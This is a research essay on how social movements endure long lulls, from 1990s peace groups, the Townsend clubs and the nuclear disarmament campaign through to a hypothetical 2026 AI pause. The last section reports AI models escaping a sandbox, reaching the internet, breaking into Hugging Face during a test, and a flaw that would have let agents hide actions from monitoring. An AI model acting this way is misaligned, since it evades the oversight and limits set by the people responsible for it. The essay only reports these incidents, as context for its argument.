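Kim found that groups with more members were less likely to die, while those that relied more on lawsuits were more likely to. Groups formally affiliated with a larger body had about 2.7 times the odds of dying, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. All these results are based on only 35 deaths, too few to reliably separate the effects of a dozen predictors. Failure could also cause low membership, because people leave a group that is visibly failing.

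The surveys counted organisations, so nobody knows how many activists from the 90 missing peace groups stayed active elsewhere, as Bloomington's feminists did when their organisations dissolved. An organisation can also survive but no longer sustain a movement.

### The Townsend clubs

In 1933 Francis Townsend, an elderly California doctor, proposed that the government pay $200 a month to every citizen over 60 who stopped working and promised to spend the money within a month. The payments were meant to support the old and revive the economy. Townsend clubs spread across the country and attracted perhaps two million members. Congress never adopted the plan, but it passed the Social Security Act in 1935, and old people's incomes improved as the Depression ended and benefits rose. By the early 1950s the organisation had lost well over nine-tenths of its members.

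In a 1955 article, the sociologist Sheldon Messinger studied what remained of the Townsend movement. He observed that a movement's organisations may stay intact long after the movement has lost its impetus, and asked how they adapt. The Townsend leaders had turned much of their effort to raising money, partly by selling products such as vitamin pills under Townsend's name. The clubs spent more of their time on cards and other entertainment. The leaders still endorsed the pension plan, and no one had decided to abandon it, but keeping the organisation going had become their main concern, a change sociologists call goal displacement.

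When recruits stop coming, the leaders depend on the members they have, so they reasonably offer whatever those members will pay for or turn up to. People who joined to campaign for the pension plan find less to do and leave. Those who remain care more about socialising, which gives the leaders another reason to provide it. After some years, the organisation could have regular events and a balanced budget but nobody who knows how to lobby for a pension.

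Festivals and softball did not stop Bloomington's feminists from defending an abortion clinic, so entertainment was not in itself the problem. The difference may be that they still had a grievance that could draw them back into politics, whereas Social Security had removed much of the reason for the Townsend plan. Gornick and Meyer argue in *Changing Political Opportunity*, a study of the American movement against rape, that a movement's success should be judged by its prospects for continued mobilisation as well as by changes in policy. By that standard, a partial victory can harm a movement by satisfying so many supporters that those who remain can never again assemble a following.

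### The temperance women after repeal

The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) lost its influence even though it kept its aim. It had campaigned against alcohol since 1874 and helped bring about national Prohibition, which lasted from 1920 until its repeal in 1933. The union lost many members in the 1930s, but it still had roughly 250,000 in the early 1950s, more than a hundred times as many as the National Woman's Party.

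The sociologist Joseph Gusfield found in a 1955 article that wives of professional men and business owners made up a shrinking share of the union's local leaders. In the nineteenth century, members had mostly been respectable middle-class women who wanted to help poor people and immigrants live as they themselves did. After repeal, much of the middle class accepted moderate drinking, and the union directed its anger at those who did.

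Loyal members could still hold meetings, pay dues and keep demanding total abstinence, but they had lost much of the social standing that once made politicians listen to them. A softer position might have kept more middle-class members, but would have meant giving up the belief that united the loyal ones.

A new campaign about alcohol eventually began outside the WCTU. Candy Lightner founded the organisation now called Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her daughter. Four years later, Congress used highway funds to push the states into raising the drinking age to 21. The WCTU still existed but had no evident part in starting the new campaign, which condemned drunk drivers rather than drink. Someone who studied the revival or the WCTU alone could miss this, either by overlooking the WCTU or by assuming that its long survival had made the revival possible.

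An organisation that dies can also leave more behind than one that lasts. In a study summarised by Colwell and Bond, Staggenborg compared two women's groups in Chicago. The centralised group survived and won some changes in policy, but its goals narrowed and it became less able to try new tactics. The decentralised group died, but it was more inventive, creating an alternative institution and adding items to the centralised group's agenda. Counting only the organisations that survive would miss these achievements.

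### Missed chances to influence policy

A core can also fail during the quiet years. In a 1999 article, *Missed Opportunities*, Traci Sawyers and David Meyer argued that movements in abeyance miss chances to influence policy. Governments keep making decisions when a movement shrinks. A commission reports, a court overturns a rule or a bill needs a few more votes, and a movement with only a skeleton staff may notice too late or have nobody to send. Scholars of abeyance usually overlook these losses because they judge the core by what it passes on to the next mobilisation.

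The peace surveys show how far this kind of activity can fall. The table gives the percentage of groups that reported each activity.

| Activity | Larger groups, 1988 | Larger groups, 1992 | Smaller groups, 1988 | Smaller groups, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited members of Congress | 70 | 52 | 63 | 42 |
| Monitored arms control legislation | 62 | 43 | 57 | 42 |
| Testified at congressional hearings | 27 | 19 | 11 | 3 |
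| Helped to draft national legislation | 17 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

The 1992 columns cover only surviving groups, which were presumably among the more capable in 1988. The fall among the survivors may therefore have been steeper than the table suggests, and the groups that had died were by then doing none of this work. This happened while Congress was deciding how much to cut military spending after the Cold War, probably the movement's best chance in decades to press its demands.

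The Gulf War was a more urgent test. The United States began sending troops to the Persian Gulf in August 1990 and went to war in January 1991. Peace groups were more likely to oppose the war in January than the deployment in August. Colwell and Bond conclude that the movement was not mobilised enough in August for most groups even to oppose the deployment formally. In January the Senate authorised force by 52 votes to 47, so three senators changing sides would have reversed the result. It is unclear whether a stronger campaign that autumn would have persuaded them, or whether losing the vote would have stopped President Bush, who maintained that he did not need Congress's permission.

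That uncertainty affects any claim that a movement missed a chance. A researcher has to show that the decision was really open and that a larger or more alert movement could have changed it, which is hard to prove, though easy to imagine afterwards. A small core can also use a chance when it comes, as the National Woman's Party did in 1964 with hardly any members.

### A hostile climate or bad decisions

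Taylor and many other scholars emphasise outside conditions. Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, calls the importance of context the essential insight of research on political opportunity. But Laurel Holland and Sherry Cable argued in 2002 that choices and relationships inside a group also cause decline and resurgence, so a group might go quiet in a fairly favourable climate or recover in a poor one.

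All the small groups in the peace surveys went through the end of the Cold War, yet 37 per cent died and the rest survived. The political climate can explain why so many died in those four years, but to explain why one group died and a similar one in the next town survived, one has to look at the groups themselves. *The pitfalls of winning* (2010) studied the journals of the two main American suffrage organisations between 1910 and 1930. It similarly found that their responses to a favourable or hostile environment depended on how they worked internally, and that single-issue organisations responded more quickly.

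Groups cannot choose all their internal differences, such as their age, but they have more control over their structure and leadership. Colwell and Bond report that Pam Solo, a senior staff member of the freeze campaign, blamed its failure to last partly on power struggles, poor coordination, elitism and irreconcilable political differences. Her view deserves weight because she was there, but participants in a defeated campaign may blame one another too readily because they see their colleagues' mistakes more closely than the public's loss of interest.

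Holland and Cable's argument matters most for what a core can do to survive. If members' own decisions, rather than the political climate, cause even a third of the cases in which cores die out, members have good reason to agree on how to choose leaders and resolve disputes while they still have enough people to do it.

### Loyalty against recruitment

The qualities that hold a core together also tend to keep other people out. Newcomers may want to change the core's demand, and allies expect a say in decisions. The National Woman's Party protected its amendment by refusing to expand, but this left it with few young members and several enemies among other women's organisations.

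A core that stops taking in new members shrinks slowly. If it starts with 40 people and loses 5 per cent of them a year, it has 14 left after twenty years and 9 after thirty. The loss is barely noticeable in the first few years, and meetings may even improve as dissenters leave. By the time members see the problem, those who could have attracted younger people may be too old or too tired to do it.

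Defenders of exclusive cores can reasonably reply that broad recruitment may be impossible in such years. If hardly anyone wants to join, a group that opens its membership loses its unity without gaining a following. Exclusiveness might then be a result of decline, as members of a group that nobody wants to join come to think of themselves as a select few. The peace movement offers some support for this. In both surveys, its groups rated independence from alliances and coalitions among their lowest values, yet about a third of them died in four years. Openness to allies evidently did not save those groups, but without a set of closed groups for comparison, we can't tell whether closed ones would have done worse.

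The defence of exclusiveness is a strong argument against seeking a mass membership, but it does not justify recruiting nobody. To stay at 40 members, the core in the example needs two recruits a year. A country that is indifferent to the cause could still contain two people a year who care about it, and the core could spend a long time getting to know each of them before giving them a vote. If it cannot find even two, it has learned something important about its prospects.

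To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare groups that survived with similar groups that failed. They could start from a list like the *Grassroots Peace Directory* and record each group's admission rules, income, staff and age before the decline began. They would then follow every group and its members for twenty or thirty years, through the next large mobilisation if there was one. If 10 per cent of closed groups and 20 per cent of open ones lasted twenty years, a study would need about 200 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The directory listed enough groups for this, but the peace surveys stopped after four years.

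That would show whether openness helps a core survive. To find out whether surviving cores cause revivals, researchers would also have to compare towns or countries where a core lasted with others where it died for an accidental reason, such as a fire or the sudden death of its organiser. Cores might last longest where the cause was already popular, and that popularity, rather than the core, might produce the revival.

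### Signs that a core is failing

A fall in recruitment is the earliest warning that a core may die out. A core can record how many active members it gains and loses each year, and how many of the people doing essential work joined in the last five years. The total on its membership list changes more slowly. Membership figures alone would have understated the trouble the small peace groups were in between 1988 and 1992. Their median membership fell by 29 per cent, from 63 to 45, while their median spending fell by 55 per cent, from $6,250 to $2,800.

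The source of the money matters as well as the amount. An organisation that lives on sales, rents or legacies can survive without convincing anyone of its cause. Such income may keep a useful core alive, as it did for the National Woman's Party, but it also removes the signal that falling donations would give. It also helps to look at who raises the money. Among the larger peace groups with governing boards, the share whose boards raised funds fell from 73 per cent in 1988 to 29 per cent in 1992.

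Changes in a group's message are harder to interpret. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, by Sam Marullo, Ron Pagnucco and Jackie Smith, found that peace groups moved from specific proposals such as the nuclear freeze to broader and more radical accounts of what was wrong with the world. Among larger groups, the share with social justice as a major goal rose from 55 to 71 per cent, and the share that named the environment rose from 21 to 40 per cent. The researchers interpreted the new messages as attempts to keep committed activists, who accept a more complicated analysis than the general public does. On that view, a group whose literature makes sense only to its own members is preparing to shrink.

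But some of the change may have come from groups closing, since national groups with a narrow focus were less likely to survive to the second survey. The end of the Cold War had also made some old proposals obsolete. A broader programme is therefore a warning sign mainly when the group can no longer state a demand that an official could grant, or when it adds goals faster than people to work on them. Colwell had found in 1988 that the smaller peace groups chose more major goals than the larger ones, which she considered unrealistic for volunteers with little money.

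Another test is how a core responds to events. Its members can check how quickly they reacted to the last relevant bill, court case or accident, and whether anyone outside the group asked for their help. A slow reaction may only mean the group is short of staff. But if journalists, officials and younger activists have all stopped calling, the core may have kept its people and beliefs while losing the contacts that would make them useful.

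Goal displacement is the hardest failure for members to see, because they are busy and the organisation may be solvent. It is easiest to see when the group has to choose between its aim and its own comfort, so one can ask when it last gave up money, members or an easy success to protect its aim, as the National Woman's Party did when it refused the Hayden rider.

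## How did the campaign against nuclear weapons last from the 1963 test ban to 1980?

The campaign against nuclear weapons lasted from 1963 to 1980 mainly inside organisations that also did other work. Most groups that had campaigned for a test ban collapsed, shrank or turned to the Vietnam War, while pacifist bodies, scientists' groups and research institutes kept a few people employed and in touch. The campaign's history is probably the closest parallel to an AI pause. Scientists who understood a technical danger helped start the campaign, governments reached a partial agreement, and the public then lost interest although the danger remained.

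### How far concern fell

The US Senate ratified the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 24 September 1963. The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how American concern about nuclear weapons then fell. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 per cent did. When a 1969 Gallup poll asked for the two or three most important problems, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent nuclear war. The questions differed, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. Magazine articles about nuclear weapons also became much rarer after 1963.

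These polls measured how much people thought about the bomb, not whether they approved of it. *Better Active Today than Radioactive Tomorrow* (von Hippel, 2004), a review of Lawrence Wittner's history of the movement, notes that Wittner quotes thirty years of polls from many countries in which the public overwhelmingly rejected nuclear weapons. People probably still agreed with the campaign, even though they had stopped paying attention to it.

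The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. The decline of the main test-ban group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), is harder to measure. SANE had about 130 chapters and 25,000 people by the summer of 1958, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy*. Boyer gives no later figures for its membership or budget. A summary by the reference publisher EBSCO indicates that SANE was already losing members before the treaty, and that the treaty sped up the loss.

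The decline came later in some other countries. Wittner's chapter *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (1998) estimates that 200,000 people joined antinuclear marches in 13 countries in the spring of 1962, and half a million in 20 countries in 1964. Within a few years the campaign had almost vanished there too.

### Why a partial agreement was enough

Boyer found two popular explanations for the decline insufficient. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people numb themselves to a threat too terrible to face, while others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and arms companies. Both pressures existed throughout the Cold War, so neither can explain why concern was high in 1961 and low in 1966.

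Boyer first points to the treaty, which made the danger seem smaller and harder to notice. In the 1950s, fallout had put radioactive strontium-90 into wheat and milk, so parents in St Louis had reason to worry about their families' food. Once testing moved underground, they lost that reminder. The superpowers also signed further agreements and got on better, so people feared war less partly because it had become less likely.

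But the arms race continued. The United States developed missiles that could each carry up to sixteen separately targeted warheads. It also conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, though a moratorium had stopped American testing for almost three of those earlier years. The physicist Bernard Feld concluded in 1975 that the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

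Nuclear technology also came to look friendlier. Officials promised cheap power and medical wonders, and 37 nuclear power plants were operating in the country by 1973. Meanwhile, nuclear strategy had become the domain of a small group of specialists, whose theory of deterrence held that large arsenals prevented war. Citizens who doubted this had little access to the information they needed to argue with them.

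Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that mobilisation declines when political institutions seem able to manage a problem, even if they have not solved it. Arms control gave governments a way to manage domestic opposition as well as the Soviet Union, which helped protect the arms race from protest. The test ban treaty was a partial victory that made the next campaign harder, as Social Security was for the Townsend clubs.

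### What Vietnam took and what it left

The Vietnam War drew away many of the activists who remained. In November 1965, SANE organised a march that Peace Action, its successor, describes as the largest antiwar demonstration up to that time. By July 1966, "Disarmament-Nuclear Tests-Non-Proliferation" had become item 9 on the agenda of SANE's board, and almost every other item concerned Vietnam. The board decided that the war must come first until it ended.

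SANE hoped that the issue would bring back members and money, but it divided the organisation. Its co-chairman Benjamin Spock, the famous baby doctor, aligned it with the radical wing of the antiwar movement. After a conference in September 1967 brought the dispute into the open, the executive director, Donald Keys, and the co-founder Norman Cousins resigned, and Spock soon left too. SANE dropped "Nuclear" from its name in 1969. It still gave the subject some attention, since the Penn Libraries catalogue *SANE, Inc. Greater Philadelphia Council (Pa.) Records* lists files on weapons of mass destruction from 1968 to 1975. The Philadelphia council disbanded in 1976, though much of its staff continued as a national educational fund.

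Besides Vietnam, SANE had so few young people because of how it responded when Senator Thomas Dodd accused it of harbouring communists in 1960. It excluded communists and revoked the charter of its Greater New York committee. The chemist Linus Pauling and the pacifist A. J. Muste resigned as directors, and the student branch broke away. Like the National Woman's Party, SANE protected itself by controlling its membership, and it lost many younger activists.

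Many of those students went on to the New Left. Todd Gitlin helped lead a protest over nuclear arms that brought 5,000 students to Washington in February 1962, and by the following year he was president of Students for a Democratic Society (SDS). SDS assumed that the government's experts had enough sense to avoid nuclear war, and it focused on poverty, civil rights and later Vietnam. Its members also disliked SANE's reliance on famous names and newspaper advertisements. By the late 1960s the two generations barely spoke to each other, so skills could not easily pass between them.

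Boyer treats the Vietnam War mainly as a loss for the antinuclear cause, but opposing it also trained organisers. Meyer (2003), in *Social Movements and Public Policy*, describes how the draft brought small pacifist groups more recruits than they could handle. Most left when the draft ended, but those who stayed had run large campaigns, and after 1975 they were free to work on something else. Religious leaders started Clergy and Laity Concerned in 1965 to oppose the war, and by 1979 it was backing a halt to American nuclear weapons production. Even Gitlin wrote in 1983 that he had returned to the politics of his antinuclear student group.

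### Pacifists with other work

The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker relief and peace organisation founded in 1917, did not depend on public interest in nuclear weapons. It could move its staff to Vietnam or to refugee relief and bring them back later. It had helped to found SANE, and its staff and local offices remained after SANE's chapters closed.

AFSC also kept its skills in use. By its own account, in the mid-1970s it taught nonviolent resistance to two alliances against nuclear power plants, the Clamshell Alliance in New England and the Abalone Alliance in California. AFSC also wrongly claims that the Clamshell Alliance stopped the Seabrook plant, where one of the two planned reactors has operated since 1990, so its other claims about its influence need some caution too.

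A movement against particular weapons was already recovering by then. Von Hippel credits it with two early victories under President Carter, who abandoned the B-1 bomber and the neutron bomb. AFSC and Clergy and Laity Concerned had campaigned together against the B-1. The bomber's cost also gave Carter a reason to cancel it, so it is uncertain how much the activists influenced his decision. But the campaign shows that they could organize nationally before relations with the Soviet Union collapsed.

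Churches also kept a moral argument alive. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council condemned any act of war that aimed to destroy whole cities, and some Catholics asked how a government could then threaten such an act. These arguments were far from an organised campaign, but they gave priests and bishops a reason to listen when one began.

### Scientists, officials and money

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), founded by veterans of the wartime bomb project, preserved technical knowledge and contacts in Congress. It had very little money. Before the treaty, its council considered a motion to spend up to $1,000 on briefing members of Congress about the test ban and disarmament. FAS was still tiny in 1970, when Jeremy Stone became its director, and for some years he was nearly its whole staff.

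Pugwash kept Soviet and Western scientists in contact during the Cold War. It began in 1957 as a meeting in the Nova Scotia village of that name, and held regular conferences where they could talk privately. At one in India in 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overcome them. Their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced, because defence seemed to them obviously better than attack.

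The Council for a Livable World, which the physicist Leo Szilard founded in 1962, asked supporters to donate to Senate candidates who favoured arms control. These candidates were often in small states, which have as many senators as large ones but where a modest sum went further. One of the first candidates the Council backed, George McGovern of South Dakota, won by 597 votes. The Council's help might have decided a race that close, but so might almost any other help.

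These carriers had their best opportunity when the US government proposed to build anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences. In 1967 Jerome Wiesner, the provost of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that the public seemed to care little about the issue either way. Boyer describes a debate mainly among strategists, columnists and a small band of arms-control specialists, though it drew more press and public attention later in the decade. The Senate narrowly approved the system in August 1969. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two ABM systems each.

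Meyer counts the ABM treaty as a win for the activists, though one that peace campaigners couldn't easily boast about, because it left offensive missiles in place. Both governments also had financial reasons to sign. In 1969 the activist scientists had come close to winning a Senate vote with far less public support than the test ban had attracted. This complicates the claim by Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) that activist scientists began to have some successes in Congress when the public was listening. The scientists probably needed a question on which experts and senators already disagreed.

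Activists also had a possible refuge inside government. Meyer describes the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, created in 1961, as a "habitat" for people who wanted restraint in the arms race. But its officials learned to talk about arms control but not disarmament, and a president could replace them.

### From Forsberg's call to a mass campaign

Randall Forsberg learned about arms control outside SANE during the quiet years. She started as a typist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which the Swedish government had set up in 1966. There she discovered that talks on a test ban had broken down because the United States insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only three. She wondered why they had not compromised on five. She later studied for a doctorate at MIT.

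According to Bradford Martin's *Calling to Halt*, a chapter on the freeze campaign, Forsberg joined a delegation that AFSC sponsored to the Soviet Union in 1979 to explore whether a moratorium on nuclear weapons was feasible. AFSC, Clergy and Laity Concerned and the Fellowship of Reconciliation, an older pacifist group, were then asking the United States to stop building nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Later that year, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, published by the Arms Control Association, Forsberg told a meeting of Mobilization for Survival, the coalition these groups supported, that the great majority of Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop.

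Peace group leaders urged her to write a formal proposal, and in late December 1979 she began drafting the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It asked both countries to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, in language a newcomer could follow. AFSC and the Fellowship of Reconciliation signed quickly, but according to AFSC, its New England peace staff had a soul-searching discussion about whether to support a demand that fell short of abolition. A core group that held more strictly to abolition might have refused to sign.

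Other people first put the freeze to voters. Randy Kehler, who had opposed the Vietnam War, worked at the Traprock Peace Center in western Massachusetts. He and his colleagues collected signatures at supermarkets for a ballot measure in favour of a freeze by both sides, and held house meetings and film showings through the summer and autumn of 1980. That November, voters in three state senate districts approved the measure by about three to two. Kehler later became the freeze campaign's national coordinator.

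In March 1981 activists met in Washington to agree on a strategy. Some wanted to use the demand for a nuclear freeze to attack militarism in general, but the conference chose to focus on the freeze itself and build local support for it. Sixteen towns in Vermont and New Hampshire passed freeze measures that month. A year later, 159 of Vermont's 180 towns had done so. In June 1982 about three-quarters of a million people marched to Central Park in New York.

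Much of this growth came through organisations that did not work on nuclear weapons. According to Common Dreams (2018), campaigners introduced freeze resolutions at the conventions of churches, unions and professional associations, and the resolutions almost always passed. A local organiser who persuaded one denomination could reach thousands of congregations without building her own membership.

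The veterans were useful largely because they stayed in the background. Harold Willens, a millionaire who had also opposed the Vietnam War, paid for media consultants and direct mail in California, where the campaign gathered more than 700,000 signatures. He advised Kehler, a veteran of the 1960s, to "scrap the 1960s retreads". The campaign used the veterans' experience but hid much of the collective identity that had kept them together.

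### How much was superpower tension

Relations between the superpowers were collapsing while Forsberg was writing. In December 1979, NATO decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan won the presidency on the day of the Massachusetts vote and brought in officials who believed the United States could fight and win a nuclear war.

The pacifist groups' moratorium, Forsberg's proposal and Kehler's local campaign all preceded Reagan's presidency, so his policies cannot have produced them, but the movement grew most after he took office. Western Europeans also held huge protests against the new missiles without needing an American proposal. Some mass protest would therefore probably have occurred in the United States without Forsberg.

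In a talk published in Peace Magazine as *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, Wittner attributes the campaign's late-1970s revival to the renewed Cold War and to two earlier causes, the end of the Vietnam War and public fear of nuclear power. Nuclear plants had once made the atom seem friendly, but now they frightened people.

But tension with the Soviet Union alone does not reliably help a disarmament movement. Boyer notes that opposition to nuclear tests in the 1950s fell when relations with the Soviet Union worsened and rose when they improved. Meyer adds that the first postwar campaign faded as fear of the Soviet Union overtook fear of nuclear war. The tension of 1980 could also have weakened the movement, and it did help elect Reagan.

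Forsberg's main contribution was a demand that people could support even if they distrusted the Soviet Union. A *New York Times*/CBS poll found that 72 per cent of Americans supported a freeze, but support and opposition roughly reversed if the freeze would leave the Soviets ahead. A one-sided moratorium would presumably have had much less support. When the renewed danger gave people a reason to act, the surviving groups could offer them a demand they found acceptable.

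Political opportunity, which Meyer emphasizes, explains another part of the growth. He argues that experts who are losing an argument inside government turn to the public for help. The early supporters of Forsberg's call included George Kennan, the diplomat who had helped design Cold War policy, and the former CIA director William Colby. Activists could not have created this split among experts, but they had a proposal ready for the losing side to sign.

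### Which carriers were useful

The table distinguishes what each carrier preserved from what it contributed when the freeze began.

| Carrier | What it kept alive, 1963–80 | Contribution to the start of the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| AFSC and the Fellowship of Reconciliation | Paid staff, local organisers, training | Large: early backing, and AFSC's delegation to the Soviet Union |
| SIPRI and MIT | Technical expertise | Large, through Forsberg |
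| Vietnam-era activists | Campaign experience, some money | Large, especially locally |
| FAS | Expertise, contacts in Congress | Modest |
| Pugwash | Contacts with Soviet scientists | Little visible |
| Council for a Livable World | Money for Senate candidates | Little visible |
| SANE | A name, a few staff, some local groups | Small at first, larger once the campaign grew |

SANE is the closest example of a group that simply persisted. It had dedicated staff, such as Sanford Gottlieb, who joined in 1960 and worked for arms-control groups for 34 years, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Disarming Director*. But the demand, the person who wrote it and its first local victory all came from outside SANE. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Nuclear Protest Movements*, SANE grew alongside newer groups when the Cold War returned. It then helped to organise the Central Park march,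 so its survival eventually mattered.

The table understates how useful Pugwash and the Council were, because their work did not depend on a mass campaign. The Council could help elect a senator even in a year without marches. FAS became more valuable after the revival. In 1983 its officials began meeting a committee of Soviet scientists led by Evgeny Velikhov, who turned out to be a key adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985. Von Hippel, a former chairman of FAS, is not a neutral judge of its importance, but the two groups did carry out a joint study from 1987 on how to verify the destruction of warheads. FAS could take part because it still had physicists who understood the subject.

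## How would a long AI pause differ from the quiet periods that have been studied?

As of early December 2026, no government or treaty requires AI companies to stop developing more capable models. The closest thing to a legal pause is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules for it. The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

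An international pause looks no closer. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. He and President Xi did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement would not stop anyone from building a more capable model.

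### What companies have paused so far

Two companies have paused some of their own training. OpenAI did so in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

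Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model until January at the earliest, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The delay is partial, because smaller-scale research continues inside the company (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents the delay and related measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

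Each of these pauses covered part of one company's work for a matter of weeks, and the company could end it at any time. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary. It covers how companies check their systems and does not require them to stop developing new ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

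### Who could form a core

The most visible campaigners are in PauseAI, a confederation of groups in 17 countries. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a press report from October 2026, also describes Pull The Plug, a British group that started in January, has about 300 members and disrupts industry events. Their demonstrations are small. Hundreds of people joined Pause AI UK's London march in November, compared with just over 300 at a similar march in February, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* reports that about 100 people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters the same month, and that the organisers announced rallies in about 20 cities. ControlAI, another campaign group, focuses on persuading legislators.

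The research and policy bodies are older. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded in 2000, and two of its leaders wrote the 2025 best-seller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Future of Life Institute organised a 2025 open letter against superintelligence, which had more than 50,000 signatures when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it.

Press accounts of these groups report crowd sizes and sign-ups but seldom payrolls or budgets, so it is hard to tell which groups could pay for an office through five quiet years. The Future of Life Institute probably could, because in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million on paper, though the sum it could spend was smaller. Pull The Plug has an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry, and Formosa Deportiva reports that people in technology fund several similar campaigns.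 Some of this money might disappear if a pause hurt the industry it comes from.

AI lab employees are the largest group with technical knowledge. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an unofficial copy of the list, shows 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. By the next day, 1,224 people had signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

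Most of these signers have not committed to a pause. They asked for the means to slow down, and Amodei signed even though he rejects a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The current employees who publicly backed the Sanders and Casar bill are better candidates for a core. The Los Angeles Times names two of them: Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

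No country has lived through a long AI pause, so the comparisons below are inferences from earlier movements and from how the AI industry worked in 2026.

### A partial victory with rich opponents

The National Woman's Party faced hostility and defeat in the years after 1945, whereas a pause would give the AI safety coalition much of what it had asked for. The coalition could lose more supporters through that success than it would through hostility, as the party had earlier lost supporters through winning the vote.

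PauseAI's recruitment also suggests that the group would lose supporters during a long pause. Its volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test in July. They reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If bad news brings in volunteers this quickly, a few years without bad news would probably leave the group with little more than its organisers.

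But a pause might not stop the bad news. The test ban of 1963 took fallout out of milk, whereas a pause on new models would leave the existing ones in use. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Unless the rules also withdrew the existing models, people would still have reasons to worry about AI. They might demand better security, though, without caring whether the pause continued.

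The pause would have powerful opponents from the start. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News, and investors who paid for growth would want the company to resume it. A core would know who was trying to end the pause. It might also know roughly when to expect the decision, since the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would last only until the new agency had its rules in place. The National Woman's Party, by contrast, never knew when its chance would come. A pause would therefore make a mass following harder to keep, but probably make a small core easier to keep, because its members would have something definite to defend.

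During a long pause, coalition members might still disagree about whether they had won. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei has suggested checkpoints, at which a model could advance only if its developer had evidence of specific safety properties. Someone who agrees with him could consider the job done once the checkpoints existed, while a campaigner who wants a permanent ban would see them as the way the pause ends. A coalition that includes both Amodei and PauseAI can't avoid such arguments the way the National Woman's Party did, by closing its membership.

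### Advocates who become regulators

A legal pause would need inspectors. The agency proposed in Sanders and Casar's bill would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and take advice from a board of independent experts. Many of the people who understand these systems and want strict limits on them already belong to the coalition.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, are among those doing similar work now. In 2026 they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

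Inspectors would have salaries, regular practice and a legal right to see what companies were doing. If the agency worked well, the coalition would have less need to preserve technical skill itself, but the campaign would be harder to keep going. Civil servants usually can't lobby, and a group with ten staff might lose its best three to the agency in the first year. Unlike the activists Taylor described, the coalition's most skilled members would have excellent outlets for their skills elsewhere.

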